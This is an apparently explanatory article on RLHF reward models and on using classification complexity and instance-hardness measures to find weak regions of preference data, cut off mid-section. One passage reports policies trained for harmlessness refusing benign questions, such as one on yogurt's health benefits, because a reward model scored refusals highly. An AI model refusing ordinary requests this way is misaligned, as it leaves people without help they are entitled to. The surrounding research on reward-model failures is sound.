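# Finding the weak regions of preference data with data complexity measures

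## Reward models and the three ways preference data can fail them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response, and it learns to do so from people's choices. Someone reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The prompt, both responses and a label saying which one the person preferred make up a preference pair. After training on many thousands of these pairs, the reward model can score responses that nobody has judged, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

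A reward model's usefulness depends on its scores being right for responses that no annotator has seen. Preference data cover some subjects and styles of answer densely and others hardly at all, and the quality of the labels also varies between them. A reward model can therefore be good overall but quite wrong about particular kinds of response.

### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. Developers use comparisons because most people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

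*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. Crowdworkers held written conversations with a language model, and at each turn they chose between two possible replies before the conversation continued. In the helpfulness task they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the two. They could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and gave every remaining pair the same weight. Lambert describes the same practice elsewhere, with annotators marking their preference on a scale of five or eight steps and training using only which reply won.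 The labels therefore don't distinguish an obvious choice from a fairly hesitant one, so finding the hard pairs requires some other information.

The reward model is usually a language model too, with the layer that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards:

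$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, this means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

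A few values give a feeling for the scale.

| Reward gap | Predicted share choosing the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The slope of a pair's loss determines how strongly the pair affects the reward model during training. This slope is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the label. At a reward gap of 3, it is 0.95 for a label that contradicts the model and 0.05 for one that agrees. One wrong label on a clear-cut pair can therefore cancel the effect of about twenty right ones.

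Under this formula, scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Winning a comparison also doesn't make a response good, since both responses may have been poor.

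In the last step the language model goes by the name of the policy. It generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

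Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this step, and the second term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective multiplies the old probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on a response's odds. With $\beta$ at 0.1, scoring a response 0.5 too high multiplies its odds against a correctly scored rival by about 150.

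Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so flaws in the pairs still affect the policy.

Most of the public research uses the same few datasets:

- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, from the collection just described. The version in common use has 161,000 training pairs, by the count in *RLTHF* (2025).
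- UltraFeedback has OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human annotators. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every response on four aspects; preference pairs come from comparing the scores.
- The LMSYS arena data come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie.
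- SafeRLHF separates helpfulness from harmlessness, so that researchers can train one model on each. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) puts the training part of its 30K version at about 27,000 pairs.

### Sparse, noisy and inconsistent data

Preference data are sparse wherever annotators compared no similar examples. A dataset might contain fifty thousand correctly labelled pairs about cooking, travel and homework, but none about medicines. When a user asks whether two particular drugs are safe to take together, the reward model still scores the answers, but it has to rely on features that annotators preferred on other topics. Those may have been detail and a confident tone, in which case a confident wrong answer can score higher than a cautious right one.

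Preference data lacks coverage when the compared responses do not represent the ones that the reward model has to score. Coverage concerns responses as much as prompts. For example, ten thousand pairs about medicines would be of limited use if every response was a short paragraph and the policy later drifted towards long tables.

Data are noisy where labels differ from what the annotator would choose on careful reflection. Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due. One response gives the right date, the other gives the wrong date in better prose, and a hurried annotator picks the second. A reward function that fits people's considered preferences exists, but training on such labels moves the reward model away from it.

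The harm from labeling mistakes depends on whether they are random. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a true reward gap of 3 between two responses shrinks to about 1.8 in the fitted model, which makes the model less confident but still leaves the responses in the right order. Mistakes that annotators share are worse, because extra labels reinforce the wrong order. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

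An unusual label is not necessarily a mistake, though. At a reward gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the lower-scored response 27% of the time. Some of those choices may come from people with different preferences.

Data are inconsistent where no single reward function can reproduce the comparisons. Suppose annotators compare a short, a medium and a long summary of a news article. They prefer the medium summary to the short one because it is more complete, and the long to the medium for the same reason. But when they compare the long summary with the short one, they find the long one tiresome and choose the short. The annotators would all make the same choices again, so these are not labeling errors. Yet the three reward gaps around such a cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. The Bradley–Terry model fits the cycle best by giving the three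 summaries equal scores, which predicts 50% for each comparison even though the annotators were unanimous. Lambert lists the failure of transitivity among the ways real preferences depart from the theory behind reward models.

Noise can be hard to tell from inconsistency in a real dataset. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one label, effectively by coin flip, the labels form a cycle one time in four. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that anyone's preferences are cyclic. Repeated labels on the same pairs would distinguish the two, because random errors average out while a genuine cycle remains.

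The three problems are worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. Sparse regions need new comparisons, and noisy labels need checking or repeating. Relabelling cannot fix inconsistent preferences, so the developer has to give up on a single score, perhaps by training separate reward models for different purposes or groups of users. Contradictory labels on similar pairs keep the training loss high in that region, whether they come from noise or inconsistent preferences, while a region with no pairs adds nothing to the loss.

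### Why average accuracy does not find the weak regions

The proxy reward is the trained reward model's score, and the gold reward is the score from whatever standard an experiment treats as true. Reward overoptimization is the point past which increasing the proxy reward lowers the gold reward.

The usual check on a reward model before this stage is its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of unseen preference pairs where it scores the preferred response higher. Because this is an average, it can hide poor accuracy in small regions. If 200 of 10,000 held-out pairs concern medicines, and the reward model is right on 40% of these and 75% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 74.3%. Hardly anyone would investigate a drop of 0.7 points, and if the dataset had no pairs about medicines, the measured accuracy would stay at 75%.

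Bai and colleagues found a real case in their own reward model. On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the right response 86% of the time, above a reported human average of 75%. Three of its mistakes stood out because the model was confident in them. In each, it preferred a polished, thorough but misleading response to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent account of the American electoral college that contained errors. The researchers had written that response themselves, while all the training responses came from language models, and they suggest that this gap in coverage may explain the failure.

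A reward model's accuracy is also hard to interpret. Even a perfect model would match the label only 73% of the time on pairs with a true reward gap of 1, so 73% accuracy could come from an excellent model on close pairs or a mediocre one on easy pairs. Disagreement over the labels limits accuracy too. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

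A more serious problem is that held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, while the policy moves away from that source during optimisation and may produce responses that were rare or absent in it. Liu and colleagues stress that optimisation changes which responses the reward model has to score, and can concentrate them where its errors are largest. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem before any optimisation. When they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. This matters because optimisation produces high-scoring responses. They give three reasons for the fall: good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset has fewer of them, and their scores lie closer together. Only the second of these is sparsity, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish its effect from those of the other two.

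*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used a reward model trained on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Policies optimised mainly for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model that was not used in the training penalised them. Sparse data are a likely explanation. The crowdworkers who wrote the harmlessness prompts were trying to provoke harm, so refusing was often the right answer in the data, and refusals would mostly be the preferred responses in held-out pairs from the same source too. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, whose prompts really are harmful.

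Testing on a public benchmark does not solve this problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines how well several measures of a reward model's accuracy predict the improvement of a policy trained against it. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with improvement and was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. Accuracy is more informative when the test resembles what the policy will do, but such a test needs labelled pairs from the right regions, and a developer who has not located the weak regions does not know where to collect them.

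A more useful warning would vary by region and come from the existing data. Research on classification offers two candidates. Complexity measures use labelled data to estimate how hard its classes are to separate. Instance hardness estimates the probability that models trained on the other examples misclassify a given example. Neither was designed for preference pairs. Can such a score, computed before anyone optimises a policy, identify the regions where developers should not trust the reward model?

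## How complexity and hardness measures work, and how they apply to preference pairs

Classification sorts examples into classes by their numerical features, for instance tumours into benign and malignant by size and texture. By the early 2000s many algorithms reached about the same accuracy on the standard test datasets, and some researchers began to study what makes one dataset harder than another. Ho and Basu (2002), in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, compared real datasets with randomly labelled points on a range of geometric measures. The real datasets had a clearly different structure from the random ones, and at least two independent factors affected their difficulty, so a single number is unlikely to describe how hard a dataset is.

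### Where difficulty comes from

Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, traces difficulty to three sources:

- Classes are ambiguous when no algorithm could tell some examples apart from the given features. In many fonts the letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, so only the context can settle which is which. Features can also omit what matters: the shape of a shell may reveal its species, but the time of day when someone picked it up does not.
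- The boundary between the classes can be complicated even if every example has a definite class, as on a checkerboard. In the extreme case of random labels, the shortest description of the classes may be a list of all the points.
- The data can be sparse, with too few examples for the number of features. The classifier's decisions about new examples are then largely arbitrary.

Sparse data also distort the other two. If whole subclasses are missing from the sample, a complicated problem can look "deceptively simple", and a simple one can look complicated by chance. Ho therefore calls anything computed from a fixed training set "apparent complexity".

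Each of these sources loosely corresponds to one of the three failures of preference data: ambiguity to label noise, sparsity to sparse data, and a complicated boundary to inconsistent preferences.

Ambiguity covers more than label noise, since careful annotators also split over equally good answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous either-or labels reveal the overall balance of preference on a pair but not the reasons for a split. The same labels could come from people who have a lasting disagreement, or from people who would have declared a tie if the interface had let them. Asking the same annotator repeatedly reveals lasting disagreement, and letting annotators abstain reveals hidden ties. A complexity measure computed from ordinary labels cannot identify either.

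Sparsity is the closest match, but Ho assumes that unseen examples come from the same source as the training data. A policy moves away from that source during optimisation, so a dataset can be dense in Ho's sense and still lack coverage.

The match between a complicated boundary and inconsistent preferences is the weakest. A flexible enough classifier can learn a complicated boundary from enough data, but no reward function can reproduce a preference cycle.

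### Measures for a whole dataset

*How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) surveys the measures that followed and collects 22 of them in a software package, scaled so that higher values mean harder data. The formulas below follow the paper's versions. Since $x$ and $y$ already stand for prompts and responses, $z_i$ stands for the features of example $i$ and $c_i$ for its class. There are $n$ examples with $m$ features each, and $d$ is the distance between two examples.

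F1 compares the gap between the class averages with the spread inside the classes, one feature at a time:

$$F1 = \frac{1}{1+\max_f r_f}, \qquad r_f = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\mu_{c,f}-\mu_f)^2}{\sum_c \sum_{i \in c}(z_{i,f}-\mu_{c,f})^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $\mu_{c,f}$ is the average of feature $f$ in that class, and $\mu_f$ is its average over all examples. A low F1 means that at least one feature nearly separates the classes by itself. F1 can be high for an easy problem if the boundary runs diagonally across several features, or if one class forms a ring around the other.

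L2 is the share of examples that a linear classifier $h$ gets wrong on its own training data:

$$L2 = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : h(z_i) \neq c_i\}$$

It detects classes that a flat boundary cannot separate. It is zero whether the gap between the classes is wide or very narrow. Ho warns that it can severely underestimate the true error when the training set is small.

The next three measures depend on which examples lie close together. N1 starts from a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the examples. It is the share of examples that have a link to the other class:

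$$N1 = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : i \text{ has a tree link to some } j \text{ with } c_j \neq c_i\}$$

N2 compares each example's distance to its nearest neighbour in the same class with its distance to the nearest example of the other class, its "nearest enemy":

$$N2 = \frac{R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i d(z_i, \text{nearest of same class})}{\sum_i d(z_i, \text{nearest enemy})}$$

N3 is the error rate when each example takes the label of its nearest neighbour:

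$$N3 = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : c_{\text{nearest}(i)} \neq c_i\}$$

All three rise when the classes overlap or when isolated examples labeled as one class lie among examples of the other. N1 and N2 can also be high when a straight line separates the classes, if examples lie closer to the boundary than to other examples of their own class.

Local set cardinality is based on the number of examples that lie closer to $z_i$ than its nearest enemy does. With $LS_i$ for this set, which includes the example itself,

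$$LSC = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i |LS_i|$$

A high value means that most examples have an enemy close by, so the gap between the classes is narrow or irregular.

Graph density links all examples that are closer than some radius and then removes the links between opposite classes. If $E$ is the number of remaining links,

$$\text{Density} = 1 - \frac{2E}{n(n-1)}$$

The value is high if examples are far apart, and also if close neighbours belong to different classes.

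T2 is the number of features per example, $T2 = m/n$. It is meant to measure sparsity, but Ho says she included it mostly as a link to earlier work. The volume of a space grows exponentially with the number of features, so this ratio is a poor guide to how densely the examples fill the space.

Ho tested the early versions of the measures on problems of known difficulty: 844 two-class problems from public datasets, of which 452 were linearly separable, and 100 artificial problems with random labels. L2 and F1 were among the measures that best distinguished easy problems from random ones, although none did so perfectly. N1 and N3 had a correlation of 0.96, so computing both adds little, while L2 and N3 had a correlation of 0.67. T2 was especially weak by itself, and its correlation with every other measure was at most 0.30 in absolute value. This is discouraging for finding sparse regions,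 because T2 is the measure most directly about sparsity and was one of the least informative.

### Hardness of a single example

A number for the whole dataset cannot show which part of it is weak. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, define instance hardness to fill this gap. They train a set $L$ of different learning algorithms and average the probability that each resulting model $h_j$ gives to the example's recorded label:

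$$IH(z_i, c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{j=1}^{|L|} p(c_i \mid z_i, h_j)$$

An example that every model classifies correctly and confidently has a hardness near 0, and one that every model gets wrong has a hardness near 1. Hardness is averaged over several models because an example may be hard for a linear model and easy for a decision tree. Smith and colleagues grouped 20 common algorithms by how often their predictions differed and chose nine representatives, including a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They split the data into ten parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other nine, so that no model was tested on its own training examples. They repeated this five times with new splits.

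Instance hardness shows which examples the models get wrong but not why. For the reasons, Smith and colleagues use a set of cheaper measures, among them k-disagreeing neighbours:

$$kDN(z_i) = \frac{\#\{j \in kNN(z_i) : c_j \neq c_i\}}{k}$$

where $kNN(z_i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. kDN measures how far the classes overlap around one example, and overlap turned out to be the main contributor to hardness in their experiments.

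Torquette, Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Instance hardness measures for classification and regression problems*, give versions of the dataset measures for single examples. N1 becomes the share of an example's own tree links that lead to the other class, and N2 uses the example's own two distances. For local sets and graph density, with $n_{c_i}$ for the number of examples in the same class and $E_i$ for the example's remaining links, the formulas are

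$$LSC_i = 1 - \frac{|LS_i|}{n_{c_i}}, \qquad Degree_i = 1 - \frac{E_i}{n_{c_i}-1}$$

These are the versions that could locate weak regions. A developer could average their values by topic or plot them. *Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset* (Paiva, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) plots them with a tool that places a dataset's examples on a two-dimensional map of difficulty.

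### From a preference pair to a labelled point

All these measures need numerical features, but a preference pair consists of text. The usual translation starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the embedding of prompt $x$ with response $y$. If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

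$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top z), \qquad z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$$

The pair is a single point $z$, the difference between the two embeddings, with label 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form on 550,000 pairs, with embeddings of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers depending on the model.

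The formula is logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, without the usual intercept. An intercept would add the same constant to every $w^\top z$, giving a bonus to whichever response came first. Statisticians have treated the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of logistic regression since 1988, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The paper also notes that results about neural networks for ordinary classification do not carry over directly, because one network has to score both responses.

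Swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$ and flips the label, so every pair has a mirror image that carries the same information. Measures of class balance, which the survey also includes, are therefore useless here. If a file always lists the preferred response first, all its labels are 1, but shuffling the order makes the classes about equal without changing any preferences. *ROPO* (2024) uses the same symmetry to show that label errors that depend on the class are equivalent to those that don't.

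The file order also affects the neighbour measures. If the preferred response always comes first, no neighbour can disagree, and kDN is zero for every pair. It is safest to include both versions of each pair and to exclude a pair's own mirror image from its neighbours. A disagreeing neighbour is then a pair whose two responses differ in a very similar way but for which annotators made the opposite choice.

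The earlier cycle among short, medium and long summaries forces a linear model to get at least one comparison wrong, but consistent preferences can do the same. Suppose that annotators always like the medium summary best, and that the embedding has one feature, length, with values 1, 2 and 3. Medium beats short with a difference of +1 and beats long with a difference of −1, so no single weight predicts both correctly. A reward function that peaks at medium length fits both comparisons. kDN is misleading here too, because the mirror image of the second comparison lands on the first with the opposite label. High values of L2 or kDN may therefore mean only that the reward isn't linear in the chosen features, not that the preferences are inconsistent or noisy.

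Souza, Oliveira and colleagues (2020) have already computed kDN on difference vectors, using seven neighbours, to study software that checks handwritten signatures (*A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation*). They subtracted the features of a reference signature from those of a questioned one, took absolute values, and labelled the result by whether the same person wrote both. Absolute values suit signatures because the order of the two doesn't matter. With preference pairs, they would make a pair identical to its reversed copy, so the vector would no longer show which response was preferred.

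Their results show that an example with a high kDN can still be easy to classify. Of 3,000 "random forgeries", signatures by people who made no attempt to imitate the writer, 1,138 had at least four disagreeing neighbours out of seven, so a majority vote among neighbours would get all of those wrong. The researchers' classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, got about 99% or more of them right, even among the 121 forgeries whose neighbours all disagreed. A preference pair with a high kDN may likewise be easy for a reward model.

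### Eight pairs worked through

Suppose the embedding has a single feature, the amount of detail in a response. The table shows eight pairs, followed by a ninth that the example uses later.

| Difference in detail (first minus second) | Label (1 = first response won) | Label of nearest neighbour | kDN, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
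| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 9.0 (added later) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Annotators mostly chose the more detailed response. The linear Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first response wins whenever the difference is above zero. This is wrong at −0.5 and 0.4, so the linear error is 2/8. An intercept could reduce the error to 1/8 by moving the threshold to −0.8, but only by raising the first response's score just for being first. N3 is 4/8 because the two unusual labels also cause wrong predictions for their neighbours at −1.2 and 1.0.

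The pair at −0.5 has a kDN of 2/3, as expected. The pair at −3.2 looks unremarkable but has a kDN of 1/3, because with so few examples its third-nearest neighbour is the pair at −0.5, which is 2.7 away.

Adding the mirror images lowers N3 from 4/8 to 0/16, while the linear error stays at a quarter. For example, the pair at 0.4 has a mirror image at −0.4 with label 1, next to the pair at −0.5, which has the same label. The slightly less detailed response won in both pairs, but the arbitrary order of the responses had hidden this agreement. kDN is now 2/3 for the four pairs closest to zero and 0 for the other four. These values are more sensible, since the evidence conflicts where the responses differ little and agrees elsewhere.

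Now add the lone pair at 9 with label 1, leaving the mirror images aside again. Its three nearest neighbours all have label 1, so its kDN is 0. The most isolated pair in the data gets the lowest score of all, as if it were the easiest. If its label had been 0, its kDN would have been 1. Either way, the score depends on pairs at least 5.5 away, which may have little to do with it. For the dataset as a whole, most of the measures fall or hardly change:

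| Measure | Eight pairs | With the pair at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| L2 (threshold at zero) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| N1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| N2 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| N3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Local set cardinality | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Graph density (radius 1.4) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| T2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Instance hardness would probably lead to the same conclusion as kDN, because most algorithms trained on the other eight pairs would predict label 1 at 9. Smith and colleagues describe such cases, in which an outlier lies on its own class's side of the boundary and nearly every algorithm classifies it correctly.

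Graph density responds to both isolation and disagreement, so it can't separate them. At a radius of 1.4, the pair at 9 has no links. The pairs at −0.5 and 0.4 also have none, because all their neighbours within that radius have the other label. Counting neighbours before removing any links would distinguish these cases, since the pair at 9 has no neighbours within 1.4 and the other two have two each. The distance to the third-nearest neighbour also distinguishes them, at 8.0 for the pair at 9 and at most 3.1 for the rest. A developer looking for weak regions therefore needs two numbers for each pair, one for disagreement among its neighbours and one for how far away they are.

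Even then, a region with no pairs, like medicines in the earlier example, has nothing to score. A developer would have to bring in prompts and responses from outside the data and check how far they are from it.

### Which pairs count as neighbours

With real text, measures based on embedding distance are useful only if a small distance means a relevant similarity. General-purpose embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested them on people's written opinions. They had GPT-4o write two variants of each statement, one with the same opinion in different words and one with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. An embedding that captures opinions should place the first variant closer to the original. Across 875 such cases, four widely used embeddings did so only 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. For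 example, one placed "It should be legal" closer to "It should be illegal" than to a paraphrase of the same view.

On natural data, the same embeddings ordered 58% to 65% of comparisons correctly, because people who share an opinion often share vocabulary. An embedding can therefore seem adequate on average but fail where wording and meaning don't match. This could matter a lot for preference pairs. Two answers about a drug combination may differ only in the word "not", which makes their difference vector close to zero, so its neighbours will be unrelated pairs with trivial differences.

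One alternative is an embedding from a reward model. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) fits the linear Bradley–Terry model to the inputs to a reward model's final layer, because the reward may not be linear in the original embedding. This embedding is better suited to preferences, but the reward model learned it from labels, possibly the same ones the developer wants to check. If the reward model has memorised a wrong label, it may have moved that pair next to others with the same label, and kDN would be low despite the error.

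Even with better features, one set of weights may not suit every region. Luo and colleagues kept a small reward model's embedding fixed and trained a single set of weights, which picked the right response 51% of the time on a test of user-friendliness. Another direction in the same embedding reached 80%. They chose that direction because it scored best out of 100 on a test of roughly 80 or more examples, which inflates the figure, but if all 100 had been guessing at random, the best would rarely have scored much above 65%. If annotators in one region reward a quality that matters less elsewhere, that region can have a high linear error even though its labels are good.

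Subtracting the embeddings also removes much of what the two responses share, including their topic. A pair about travel and a pair about medicines can become close neighbours simply because one response in each is longer. If people want long answers about travel and short ones about medicines, kDN will count a disagreement that is neither noise nor inconsistency. A lone pair about medicines may also appear to lie in a dense region because its difference vector resembles those of thousands of travel pairs.

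Subtraction can hide poor coverage of responses in the same way. Suppose the policy starts to produce long tables, which no annotator has compared. Two such tables may be far from all the training responses but close to each other, so their difference is near zero, which is probably the most crowded part of the space. A developer can reduce both problems by comparing only pairs with similar prompts, and by measuring distances between responses as well as between their differences.

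Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. If the features were independent and normally distributed, the distances between random points would vary by about half their average with two features, but by only about 1% with 4,096, so the nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than a random point. The effect is weaker in embeddings because their features are correlated, so a developer can reduce them to the few directions that hold most of the variation before measuring distances. T2 does not detect the problem, since it is only 0.04 for 100,000 pairs with 4,096 features, which is low.

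L2 has a related weakness when regions are examined one at a time. If a region has 3,000 pairs and the embedding has 4,096 features, a linear model can almost always fit every label exactly, even if the labels are random. L2 would then be zero regardless of label quality, so the error has to be measured on pairs the model did not train on.

The neighbour measures are feasible to compute even for large preference datasets. Lorena and colleagues give their computation time as proportional to $m \cdot n^2$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $m$ the number of features. A dataset of 100,000 pairs requires about 5 billion distances, which take up 20 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the 550,000 pairs of Luo and colleagues require about 150 billion. kDN uses only the closest few neighbours of each pair, so a program can compute the distances in blocks without storing them all, or use an approximate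 search. Instance hardness, with nine algorithms and five rounds of ten splits, requires 450 training runs, which is feasible for small models on fixed embeddings but not for reward models that are themselves large language models.

### What researchers have computed on preference data

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compute the classical measures on preference pairs. For ordinary text classification, *Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (2023) uses the probability that an example shares its label with its ten nearest neighbours, which is one minus the average kDN. For preference data, researchers have mostly devised new measures.

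Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) wrote in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that they knew of no existing efforts to measure and compare preference datasets. They proposed comparing datasets on three things: how much a reward model gains from more data, how robust it is to flipped labels, and how similar the two responses in each pair are. HH-RLHF had many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback. Its difference vectors should therefore be shorter on average, which would bring many pairs close to their own mirror images. All three comparisons describe a dataset as a whole, so they cannot locate a weak region inside it.

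*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) maps individual examples by the quality of their responses and how much that quality varies, then uses the map to select training data and check labels. Its axes describe the responses, whereas kDN describes the labels of neighbouring pairs.

Two papers from 2026 analyse the geometry of difference vectors directly. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) scales each preferred-minus-rejected difference to length one and assumes that the improvements people like share common directions. *GEOALIGN* (2026) computes an average direction of improvement, weighted by the reward gap, and scores each pair by its deviation from that direction:

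$$s = 1 - \cos(v, v_{\text{average}})$$

It then adds up the scores of all the pairs that involve a given response and treats responses with high totals as outliers. Because this comparison is global, a region where people reasonably want something different would look anomalous even if its labels were consistent. Scaling every difference to length one also hides pairs that are isolated only by the size of their difference. In the eight-pair example, each difference would become +1 or −1, so the lone pair at 9 would coincide with the pair at 0.4.

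*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying a neighbour measure to human feedback. It searches two datasets of numerical ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, for similar prompts rated by the same person, and counts a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Differences between people cannot explain these inconsistencies, because the same person gave both ratings. In one extreme case, an annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

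Their PluriHarms analysis also shows how much the choice of neighbours matters. The cases came from only seven pairs of prompts with an embedding similarity of at least 0.7. The researchers read the prompts and judged that three pairs meant the same thing and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. Those four pairs deserved different ratings, so a simple count of disagreements would have treated some correct judgments as errors. On the three equivalent pairs, 17% of the annotators' ratings still differed by more than 30 points.

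## Tests of hardness scores where the bad examples are known

kDN and instance hardness give a number for every example, but a developer who wants to repair a dataset needs to know whether the high numbers fall on bad examples. Real datasets rarely come with a list of their errors. Some researchers therefore spoil part of a dataset on purpose and count how many of the spoiled examples a score finds.

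### How common hard examples are

Smith and colleagues' study shows how common hard examples are, though they had no list of errors. They trained 28,750 models by running their nine learning algorithms on 64 datasets, and recorded the predictions for over 190,000 examples. At least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5% of the examples, and all nine misclassified 2.3%. Only 38.3% of the examples were classified correctly by every algorithm.

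Their case for class overlap as the main cause rests largely on kDN, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often examples were misclassified, the highest of any single measure. Part of that correlation is built in, because three of the nine algorithms also rely on nearby examples. But it was still 0.67 for the neural network alone and for the random forest alone, neither of which looks up neighbours.

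kDN also missed some hard examples. In one case only 37% of the neighbours disagreed with the label, yet 91% of the predictions were wrong. A weighted combination of all the measures reached a correlation of 0.89. Examples from smaller classes were harder too, with an average hardness of 0.41 against 0.16 for the largest class. Mirror images remove this imbalance from preference pairs.

The evidence on whether the hard examples were errors is indirect. When Smith and colleagues removed examples with a hardness above 0.7 before training, average accuracy on the full data, including the removed examples, rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. Some of the removed examples were therefore harmful to train on, but they were not necessarily errors, because a correctly labelled example in a region where classes overlap can also be harmful.

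### Scores from the course of training

Instance hardness needs many models. A cheaper approach is to follow a single model while it trains. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, save the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to an example's recorded label after each epoch, which is one pass through the training data. Over $E$ epochs they compute the mean and the standard deviation:

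$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(c_i \mid z_i), \qquad \text{variability}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(c_i \mid z_i) - \text{confidence}_i\big)^2}$$

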